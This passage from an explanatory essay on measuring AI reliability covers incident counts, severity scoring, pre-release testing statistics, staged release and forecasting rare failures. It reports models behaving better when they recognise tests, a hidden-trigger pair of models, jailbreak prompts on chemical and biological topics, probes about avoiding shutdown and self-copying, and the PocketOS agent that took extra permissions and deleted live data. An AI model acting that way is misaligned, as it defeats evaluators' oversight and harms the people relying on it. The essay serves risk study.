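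The essay also relies on companies having good reasons to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which they consider the safest of four self-driving car companies, is also the most successful, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close. They think poor safety contributed to those failures. Four companies are too few to prove this, and crashes are unusually easy to blame on a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor say the pressure to be careful didn't work for social media, because it is hard to show that a particular product caused a particular harm.

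The essay allows for other exceptions. One company's agent might control almost every consumer device, so that a single fault could destroy data around the world. Competition might push companies to deploy AI before it's safe. The essay doesn't cover military AI. Its prediction of slow adoption could also be wrong, and small companies like PocketOS were giving agents access to live systems within about a year of its publication. If adoption is fast, the argument that deployment determines harm would still hold, but there would be less time to put safeguards in place.

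### What incident counts can show

Databases of AI incidents seem to support Yampolskiy's prediction. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 2.4-fold rise in two years.

As Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out, a count like this mixes up three things:

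reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share reported

If use quadrupled over those two years and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, incidents per use fell by about 40%. If use rose by only half and that share stayed the same, incidents per use rose by about 60%. We can't tell from the count alone which of these happened.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, compared an index of AI use with an index of incidents and found that use was growing substantially faster. This suggests that incidents per use are falling, so Yampolskiy may be right about the yearly total but wrong about the rate. The evidence is rough because it covers only three years and the incident index combines actual harm with lawsuits and with misuse that companies blocked. Consumer products also dominate the usage figures, so the result may not apply to agents at work.

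The share of incidents that people report is also changing. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news coverage. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, told TIME that the rise in reported incidents partly reflects more media attention to AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Atherton also thinks the database captures only a fraction of the harm people experience.

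The editors' research also affects the counts. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes noticing reports of fake election videos in Kosovo and then searching older local news for more. That batch therefore includes a large cluster from Kosovo, but this doesn't show that Kosovo has more AI incidents than its neighbors. Some of the other additions date from years earlier.

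### How the MIT tracker scores severity

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity scores to the database, which now has about 1,600 classified incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, including physical, financial, privacy and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic.

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a language model summarizes the news reports and lists the harms, then rates the severity of those harms in a separate step. The rating step leaves out the reporters' commentary because it had led to mistakes. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents were rated one or two levels away from what a person would give. The levels also don't match across categories, so a severe privacy breach isn't necessarily as bad as a severe injury.

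People disagree about severity too. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each rated ten incidents in ten categories. The study measured their agreement with a weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the squared difference between the ratings, so ratings three levels apart count nine times as much as ratings one level apart. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair" and which means their disagreement was about 69% of what chance would produce.

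Several language models agreed with the ratings the reviewers settled on after discussion at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the models, but it doesn't show that the ratings are reliable, because the reviewers' agreement with each other was low. Ten incidents are also too few to measure agreement precisely. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all the ratings are at one level. This may have happened here, since most incidents probably do negligible harm in most categories.

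Rating errors can create a false trend if they change over time, for instance because news reports get more detailed or the team switches to a different rating model. If the tracker instead overrates the same share of incidents every year, its count of severe incidents is too high but still grows at about the right rate. The team plans to re-rate the whole database with a newer model, which should at least make the ratings more consistent across years.

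### More serious incidents

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that the number of incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. The AI Index count of all incidents rose by 56% over the same period. If the two counts are comparable, the share of incidents with such harm grew by about a quarter.

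The rise in incidents with several kinds of harm is the best evidence in the tracker that incidents are getting worse. But much of the rise may come from deliberate misuse, whose share of these serious incidents has grown significantly over five years. A scam that uses a fake video of a celebrity can count as financial harm, malicious content and a privacy violation at once. As such scams become more common, the number of incidents with several kinds of harm rises, even if accidents are no worse than before.

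The scale can also underrate harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for deciding which incidents need an urgent response, using a similar five-level scale. In one case, the chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The case reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine the categories. A case about psychological harm from chatbots had the same problem.

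Near misses also score low, because little harm has happened yet. In another case, researchers found an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues thought it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the exposure. Severity scores take little account of luck, so a year with several near misses can look safer than it was.

### Accidents and misuse

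An accident happens when a system doesn't do what its user wants, as when an agent deletes the wrong database. In misuse, the system often does what its user wants, but the user wants to hurt someone. A more capable model should have fewer accidents per use, but it also makes a more convincing fake voice for a scammer.

Misuse makes up a large part of the records. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) breaks down the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026. Malicious actors account for 567 of them, or 38%, and system safety, failures and limitations for 314, or 21%. Most of the rest involve discrimination, misinformation or privacy, which can be accidental or deliberate. The tracker also classifies incidents separately by intent, and attributes about half of them to deliberate human action.

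Misuse is also growing faster. Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, according to Booth, and since 2023 fake videos have accounted for more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that between 2021 and 2025 the share of incidents that were intentional rose, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

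The falling share of incidents caused by a lack of capability fits the idea that better models have fewer accidents, but it doesn't prove it. If a lack of capability caused 30 of 100 incidents one year and 60 of 300 a few years later, its share would fall from 30% to 20% while the number of incidents it caused doubled. Even a fall in that number might only mean that journalists had lost interest in chatbots' silly mistakes.

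Some cases belong in both groups. In May 2026, according to Atherton's list, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok send $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. The attacker looked for and found a gap in the bot's abilities that ordinary users might never have encountered.

Accidents and deliberate misuse need different remedies. Limited permissions and reversible actions help with accidents, but they do little against a scammer whose AI is working as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse, because a model has no information about whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or fraud. They would put most of the defenses where attacks reach people, such as in email filters and browser warnings.

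The records indicate that reported AI incidents are becoming more numerous and that deliberate misuse is a growing part of them. They don't show that a typical accident is becoming more severe, or that accidents per use are increasing. To determine that, we would need reports of minor accidents as well as major ones, and a measure of how much people use each system.

The closest available evidence comes from self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it publishes the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues found no clear trend in the number of self-driving incidents, which would mean a falling rate per mile if the cars drove more each year. Incidents weighted by severity rose slightly, but the rise was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.078), and 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor. With so few serious crashes,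 one or two more could change the severity trend.

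## What testing before deployment can show

Serious failures are so rare that even years of road data may not show whether they are becoming more or less common, and a developer testing a system before release has much less data. Suppose an airline tests an agent on 1,000 refunds and finds no mistakes. That is encouraging, but the agent could still make thousands of mistakes in a million refunds.

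### The rule of three

If an agent fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

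p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the airline's 1,000 refunds, the bound is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 mistakes in a million refunds. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

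Testing will often fail to show that a system meets the target, even when it does. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of passing 3 million tests in a row, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The developer will probably want to fix the fault, but the repaired agent is a different system, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

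### What safety standards demand

Aviation's best-known target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and the limit is divided equally among them, each can occur at most once per billion hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, relates the probability of a failure to its severity, so minor failures can be much more common.

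IEC 61508 is the main industrial standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. Its strictest level allows a continuously running system less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

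| Claim to support | Highest acceptable rate | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| No more reported injuries than human drivers | 77 per 100 million miles | about 3.9 million miles |
| No more deaths than human drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Strictest level of IEC 61508 | 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| One catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

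These are minimums, because they assume nothing goes wrong. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Road tests can therefore show within a reasonable time whether self-driving cars injure people more often than human drivers do, but not whether they kill people more often.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, had reached a similar conclusion about flight software. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

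Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed a handful of bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last one would take about 340,000 years to show up.

Systems that act rarely are an exception. A flight computer handles about ten inputs per second, but if a system handles one input a month and testers can run ten a second, the test takes 16 days. An AI agent that makes a few big decisions a year might also be an exception, but only if the developer can simulate those decisions realistically and check the answers automatically. If a person needs a minute to check each answer, 3 million tests take about 25 working years.

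Engineers know that testing alone can't show that a system meets these targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". Aircraft makers therefore also rely on design and analysis. For example, the FAA's guidance covers fail-safe design, single-part failures, and common causes that could disable several parts together.

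A company could try something similar with an AI agent by adding safeguards. Suppose that 3,000 clean tests show that the agent attempts a destructive command in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, and another 3,000 show that a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 such commands. If the two fail independently, these 6,000 tests are enough to show that a destructive command gets through in fewer than one in a million tasks. But the filter may be weakest on the commands that the agent gets wrong. Butler and Finelli make this objection to running several separately written programs together. Nobody can confirm by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates, because that would again take millions of tests.

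### When the tests don't resemble use

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose an agent passes 3 million tests, but none of them includes a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of real use, and the agent fails 10% of those requests. Its real failure rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the bound. Repeating the same tests doesn't help, because a developer who runs 1,000 scenarios 3,000 times each has 3 million results but has learned about only 1,000 scenarios.

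This problem affected Epic's sepsis tool. The company developed and tested it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC is 1 for a perfect tool and 0.5 for guessing.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

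Because the tool used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, its alerts could come too late to be much use. A better test would count only alerts that came before the doctor acted. In Michigan, the tool caught 183 sepsis patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all cases.

The Michigan results come from one hospital system, and a lower alert threshold would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms. Epic later revised the tool and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. That should bring test conditions closer to those in each hospital, although a hospital's patients and practices can change afterwards.

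### Predicting success from what a task demands

A developer can't test a model on every task, so it would help to predict results on new ones. An average score is a poor guide because it gives the same prediction for easy and hard tasks. A capability profile rates the model separately on many abilities, and the developer can compare those ratings with what a new task requires.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Its lead researcher, Lexin Zhou, also led the 2024 study of 32 models. Zhou's team wrote 18 scoring guides for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model uses the guides to rate each question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For example, suppose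 a child leaves a marble in a basket and someone moves the marble while the child is away. A question about where the child will look for it might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Some of the ratings cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums that count as one question are harder to get right than a single sum. The team also rated how hard the answer is to guess, since a weak model can get a multiple-choice question right by chance.

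Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on several scales, then gave the questions to 15 models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale. To make its predictions, the team trained a small statistical program for each model that turns a question's ratings into a probability of success.

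For this program, AUC is the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. It averaged 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of training. A prediction based only on the model's average score would get 0.5. Microsoft's *ADeLe* page describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks, but that figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions that are right.

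A company could use these predictions to decide which tasks to give to a person. If the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of the same width, and failures are rare, handing over the 10% of tasks with the highest predicted risk would catch about 55% of failures at an AUC of 0.84 and 37% at 0.75. This is useful for reducing ordinary errors, but it isn't enough when one missed failure could be a disaster.

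On new benchmarks, predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, whose AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. The researchers attribute this to having too few very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands their questions cover. The ADeLe Team also acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have come out since it developed this version.

Later tests of related methods suggest that agents are harder to predict. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted which programming tasks agents would complete on two benchmarks left out of training. Their best AUCs were 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for a simple prediction from each model's average success rate. The same kind of statistical model reached 0.91 when trained on the actual results.

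In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) predicted how difficult tasks would be in 17 agent benchmarks, including web browsing, cybersecurity and mathematics. They measured the correlation between the predicted and actual order of difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when it didn't. Predictions based only on the length of the task description had a correlation of 0.10.

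Krsteski and Meyer also found that AUC can be high even when the predictions are useless. When they combined results from many agents and predicted the same difficulty for every task, the AUC was still 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. This doesn't undermine the ADeLe figures, which Zhou and colleagues calculated separately for each model, but it means Ge and colleagues' results are best judged against their simple prediction rather than against 0.5.

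In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for employers. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. The resulting scores help an employer choose which tasks to try first, but they don't show whether a system is good enough to do them. Prunty and colleagues compare the scores to an aptitude test, which can help an employer shortlist candidates but doesn't replace a probation period.

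### Searching for failures

Developers also use expert probing, often called red teaming, in which people who know the field try to make the system fail. A physician who entered a case of cholera into MYCIN would have found its blind spot on the first try, whereas a random sample of blood infections would never have included cholera. Experts are good at finding failures that arise from how the work is done, but they have time for only a limited number of attempts and mostly look where they already expect trouble.

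Automated audits let a developer check thousands of conversations overnight. One model invents situations and plays the user, and another grades the results. Grading mistakes can become a problem at this scale. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 harmless conversations, people have to read 1,000 false alarms to find what may be a handful of real failures. The models that run the audit may also share a blind spot with the model they are testing, especially if all of them learned from similar data.

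A search for weaknesses works better when it can learn from its own attempts. The program that beat KataGo at Go kept adjusting its play until it won, and so found a weakness that ordinary games hadn't exposed. New attackers also beat the repaired Go programs, so stopping one attack was poor evidence that the next would fail.

A developer can also change one condition at a time until performance drops, for example by adding background noise to a recording until a dictation program gets the dose wrong. This shows where the precipice is and how steep it is. If the program always fails above a certain noise level, the developer can find that level among 1,024 in ten steps by halving the remaining range each time. Results vary between runs, so each step needs several tries.

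This shortcut doesn't work when larger problems aren't always harder. Gemini could get 100 pairs across the river with a larger boat but struggled with four or five pairs in a smaller one, so success with many pairs didn't guarantee success with fewer. Varying one condition at a time also misses failures that occur only under an unusual combination of conditions. With ten conditions and five settings for each, there are 40 ways to change one condition from its normal setting, 720 ways to change two, and almost 10 million combinations in all.

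A search that finds a failure shows that the failure can happen, but not how often users will run into it. When a search finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts weren't a random sample of use. The developer's conclusion then depends on how likely the search was to find a gap if there was one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent has a dangerous gap. If the search would find such a gap 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 17%. If it would find the gap only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%.

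Developers rarely know which of these is closer to the truth. They could estimate this by training a known flaw into a copy of the model and checking whether the search team finds it. This test would at least reveal a very weak search, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

### Models that recognize a test

Some language models write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its results make it look safer than it is. Volkswagen deliberately equipped diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A language model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

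In the worst case, every test that the model recognizes is worthless as evidence about real use. The bound then becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × share of tests the model doesn't recognize)

If a model recognizes 90% of 3 million tests, only the other 300,000 count, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. Nobody can measure this share exactly, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real work, but they usually have to replace live accounts and payments with simulated ones, which may let the model recognize the test.

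Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a more general limit on what test answers can show. They describe two models that are identical except that one also responds to a signal that never appears in the test data. Both models give the same answers throughout testing, with the same accuracy and confidence, so no check of those answers can tell them apart better than chance. If the signal appears in real use, the model that responds to it starts to fail.

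Shakhovska and colleagues are clear that the proof shows such a pair can exist, not that it is common. It rests on the fairly simple idea that a test can't reveal how a model responds to something the test leaves out. They recommend examining how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. This is easy in their example, where the signal has a single visible weight, but much harder in a language model with billions of connections. Many companies can't do this at all because they use a model over the internet and have no access to its inner workings.

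### Tools added after the test

A test covers a particular model with particular software, tools and permissions. If a company changes any of these, the old results may no longer apply. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup than with another. Ge and colleagues found that they could estimate an agent's ability by adding a score for the model to a score for the software around it. This method works for new combinations of a familiar model and familiar software, but can't make a prediction if either is new.

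New permissions can make a system more dangerous even if it makes as many mistakes as before. Suppose PocketOS had tested its agent with a token that could only manage web domains. Railway would have refused the command to delete a volume, and the test would have recorded a failed command. In the actual incident, the agent used a more powerful token, and the same command deleted the company's live data. A developer who counts only the damage done during a test would miss this risk, so it is better to also count what the agent attempts.

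Testing every setup in advance is impractical, because ten optional tools can make 1,024 combinations. Aviation deals with a similar problem by assessing changes to approved aircraft, and the FAA's guidance has a chapter on this. A company could likewise require new tests before anyone adds a tool to an agent or widens its permissions. It would also have to prevent the agent from finding extra permissions by itself, which the PocketOS agent did.

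### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company starts with a few users or a few permissions and adds more as evidence accumulates. Real use then provides test cases, including odd requests that testers didn't think of.

The safest first stage is to run the system without letting it act. A hospital can record a sepsis tool's alerts without showing them to anyone, then compare them with what happened to the patients. This would have revealed the Epic tool's missed cases before any doctor relied on it. This kind of test works less well for agents, because an agent's actions change what happens next. If an agent drafts replies to customers but doesn't send them, the company doesn't learn how customers would have responded or what the agent would have done then.

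The next stage is to let the system act for a small share of users. Suppose an agent will eventually handle 100,000 tasks a day, fails once in 10,000, and the company takes a week to notice a failure and trace its cause. After a full release, the agent would fail about 70 times in that week. If it handled only 1% of the tasks, it would fail 0.7 times on average. But evidence arrives slowly at this scale. A month without failures at 1% covers 30,000 tasks, which is only enough to put the failure rate below one in 10,000.

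A company can also add permissions in stages, so that an agent first reads records, then makes changes that people can undo, and only later makes permanent ones. The rule of three gives a rough guide to how long each stage should last:

highest expected harm per use ≈ (3/n) × average severity

If a new permission makes each failure ten times as harmful, the agent needs a clean record ten times as long to keep the same limit on expected harm. An agent that has handled 30,000 reversible refunds without a mistake would need 300,000 before the airline let it make payments that can't be reversed. Even that record is enough only if the agent is no more likely to fail at the new task than at the old one.

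Public use can provide far more evidence than a test fleet. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025, mostly in a public taxi service. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that no company could prove driverless cars safe enough by test-driving them before release, and recommended rules that change as evidence comes in. But passengers and other road users bear the risk while the company collects this evidence.

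Early stages can still be misleading. The first users are often enthusiasts who check the system's work carefully, while later ones may trust it more and notice fewer mistakes. Attackers may not bother with a trading bot until it controls enough money to be worth stealing. A system launched in spring won't go through a Christmas rush for months. Some failures go unnoticed, such as when the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer doesn't dispute it, so the company also has to check a random sample of the tasks that seemed to go well.

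## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot help with something dangerous that it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*). ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so it would reach ten billion in four days. By the rule of three, a million tests without a failure would still be consistent with up to 30,000 failures in that time.

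Even realistic tests can miss very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations, replacing the old model's last reply with one from a new model. It used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur after release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. But the method can't measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI expects a million replayed conversations to miss a failure that happens once in ten million. To forecast rarer failures, developers need to use information from tests that the model passes.

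### Measuring near misses

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore estimates, for each prompt, the probability p that the model's answer shows the bad behavior. A prompt with a p of one in 1,000 and one with a p of one in a billion will both probably pass a single test, but the first is a million times more likely to fail it.

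The forecast takes five steps:

1. Collect an evaluation set of prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will get in use, and estimate p for each one.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S for each, the share of all prompts that score above it. With 1,000 prompts, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
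4. Fit the straight line log S = aτ + b to these ten points, where τ is the score.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set S to 1/n, solve for τ and convert it back to p.

The conversion in step 2 spreads the probabilities out so that a straight line can describe them. A p of one in a million becomes a score of −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5 and 50% becomes 0.4. Any score, however high or low, converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the line can't forecast one above 100%.

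For example, suppose the fitted line has a = −6 and b = −22.5. For the worst of 1,000 prompts, log S is −6.91, so:

τ = (−6.91 + 22.5) / −6 = −2.60

p = exp(−exp(2.60)) ≈ 0.0000014

That is about 1.4 in a million. For the worst of a million prompts, log S is −13.82, τ is −1.45 and p is about 1.4%. The same line gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | p for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 in a million |
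| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 1.4% |
| 10 million | 5.5% |

Many slightly risky prompts can together pose a larger risk than the worst prompt alone. If the model answers each of the 1,000 test prompts once, the chance of any bad answer is about two in a million. If it answers a million prompts from the same source once each, the line implies a chance of about 9%. Using 1,000 times as many prompts raises the risk nearly 50,000 times because the larger set includes rarer, riskier prompts.

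### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether they could forecast misuse. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, all designed to get instructions from a chatbot. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. The chatbots were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each from before safety training.

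For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ones. These are the average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale to factors:

| What they forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| p for the worst prompt | 50 times too high or low | 240 times |
| Share of prompts with p above a chosen level | 6 times | 4,500 times |
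| Chance of at least one bad answer | 20 times | 330 times |

The bell curve does worse because it mostly describes typical prompts, which provide little information about the worst ones.

With an average error of a factor of 50, the true value behind the 1.4% forecast in the example could easily be 0.03% or 70%. Most forecasts were closer than this, and 72% of those for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be wrong by that much. Larger evaluation sets help. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

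The researchers usually measured p as the probability of one particular sentence of instructions. They could calculate this without generating any answers, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. However, a model can give the same instructions in many different words, so this p is too low. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the answers that contained a key piece of information. The average error for the worst prompt was only a factor of 1.5, but 500 answers can't measure a p much below one in 500, so this test covered only fairly common failures.

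The researchers also tested whether instructions from a company that builds on a model could make it misbehave. They wrote 100,000 such instructions, for example telling the model to act as a health or sales assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve forecast, when no instruction in the evaluation set had made the bad choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do as an agent.

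These tests covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of prompts, but checking this would be too expensive. A forecast from 1,000 tests to ten billion uses would extend the line 10,000 times further than anyone has checked.

### When the line bends

The method assumes that the tail is straight, meaning that log S keeps falling in a straight line as the score rises. This idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three kinds of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which:

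S = 1 − exp(−exp(−(τ − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the distribution's location and β its spread. For high scores the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−x) is almost exactly x when x is tiny. So S is close to exp(−(τ − μ)/β), and taking logarithms gives log S ≈ −τ/β + μ/β. This is the straight line from step 4, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores belong to the Gumbel kind. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with training. A model's errors shrink along a fairly regular curve as developers train it for longer, and searching more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight.

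The forecast could be badly wrong if the line bends just beyond the tested range. In the example, suppose the slope is −6 for the first 1,000 prompts and −4 after that. The worst of a million prompts would then have a p of about 9% instead of the forecast 1.4%, and the evaluation set would contain no sign of the change. If the slope steepened instead, the forecast would be too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast would have some error even if the tail were perfectly straight. The highest of 1,000 scores could be a one-in-300 score or a one-in-5,000 score, but the method always treats it as about one in 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the top scores are on average rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line rises too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. This may be why only 34% of the worst-prompt forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low, since an unbiased method's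 forecasts would be too low about half the time.

### When the evaluation set misses a kind of prompt

The method also assumes that the evaluation set is representative. The set must include the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures, and drawing it at random from real use doesn't guarantee that.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of not including the trick. In that case, the line will describe only the other prompts and forecast a worst p of 1.4% in a million uses. But the trick will appear about 100 times in those million uses and work about 50 times.

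Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts could also be too low on real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured risk as the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050. The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts.

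These results look much worse than the earlier ones, perhaps because of where the prompts came from. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts on a topic from the same instructions, so the prompts were probably fairly similar. WildChat messages come from many people who want different things, so a small evaluation set can more easily miss a whole kind of prompt. Real use is more like WildChat, so developers should expect forecasts to be too low more often than the original tests suggest.

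### Training a model to be more predictable

If a model behaves quite differently on rare prompts than on common ones, the difference can't be forecast from the common ones alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small part, representing the evaluation set, and a large part, representing real use. They made a forecast from the small part, measured its error on the large part, and adjusted the model to reduce that error.

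A model can also become more predictable by getting worse. When the researchers trained a model to keep a password secret without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

They tested the main method in two settings:

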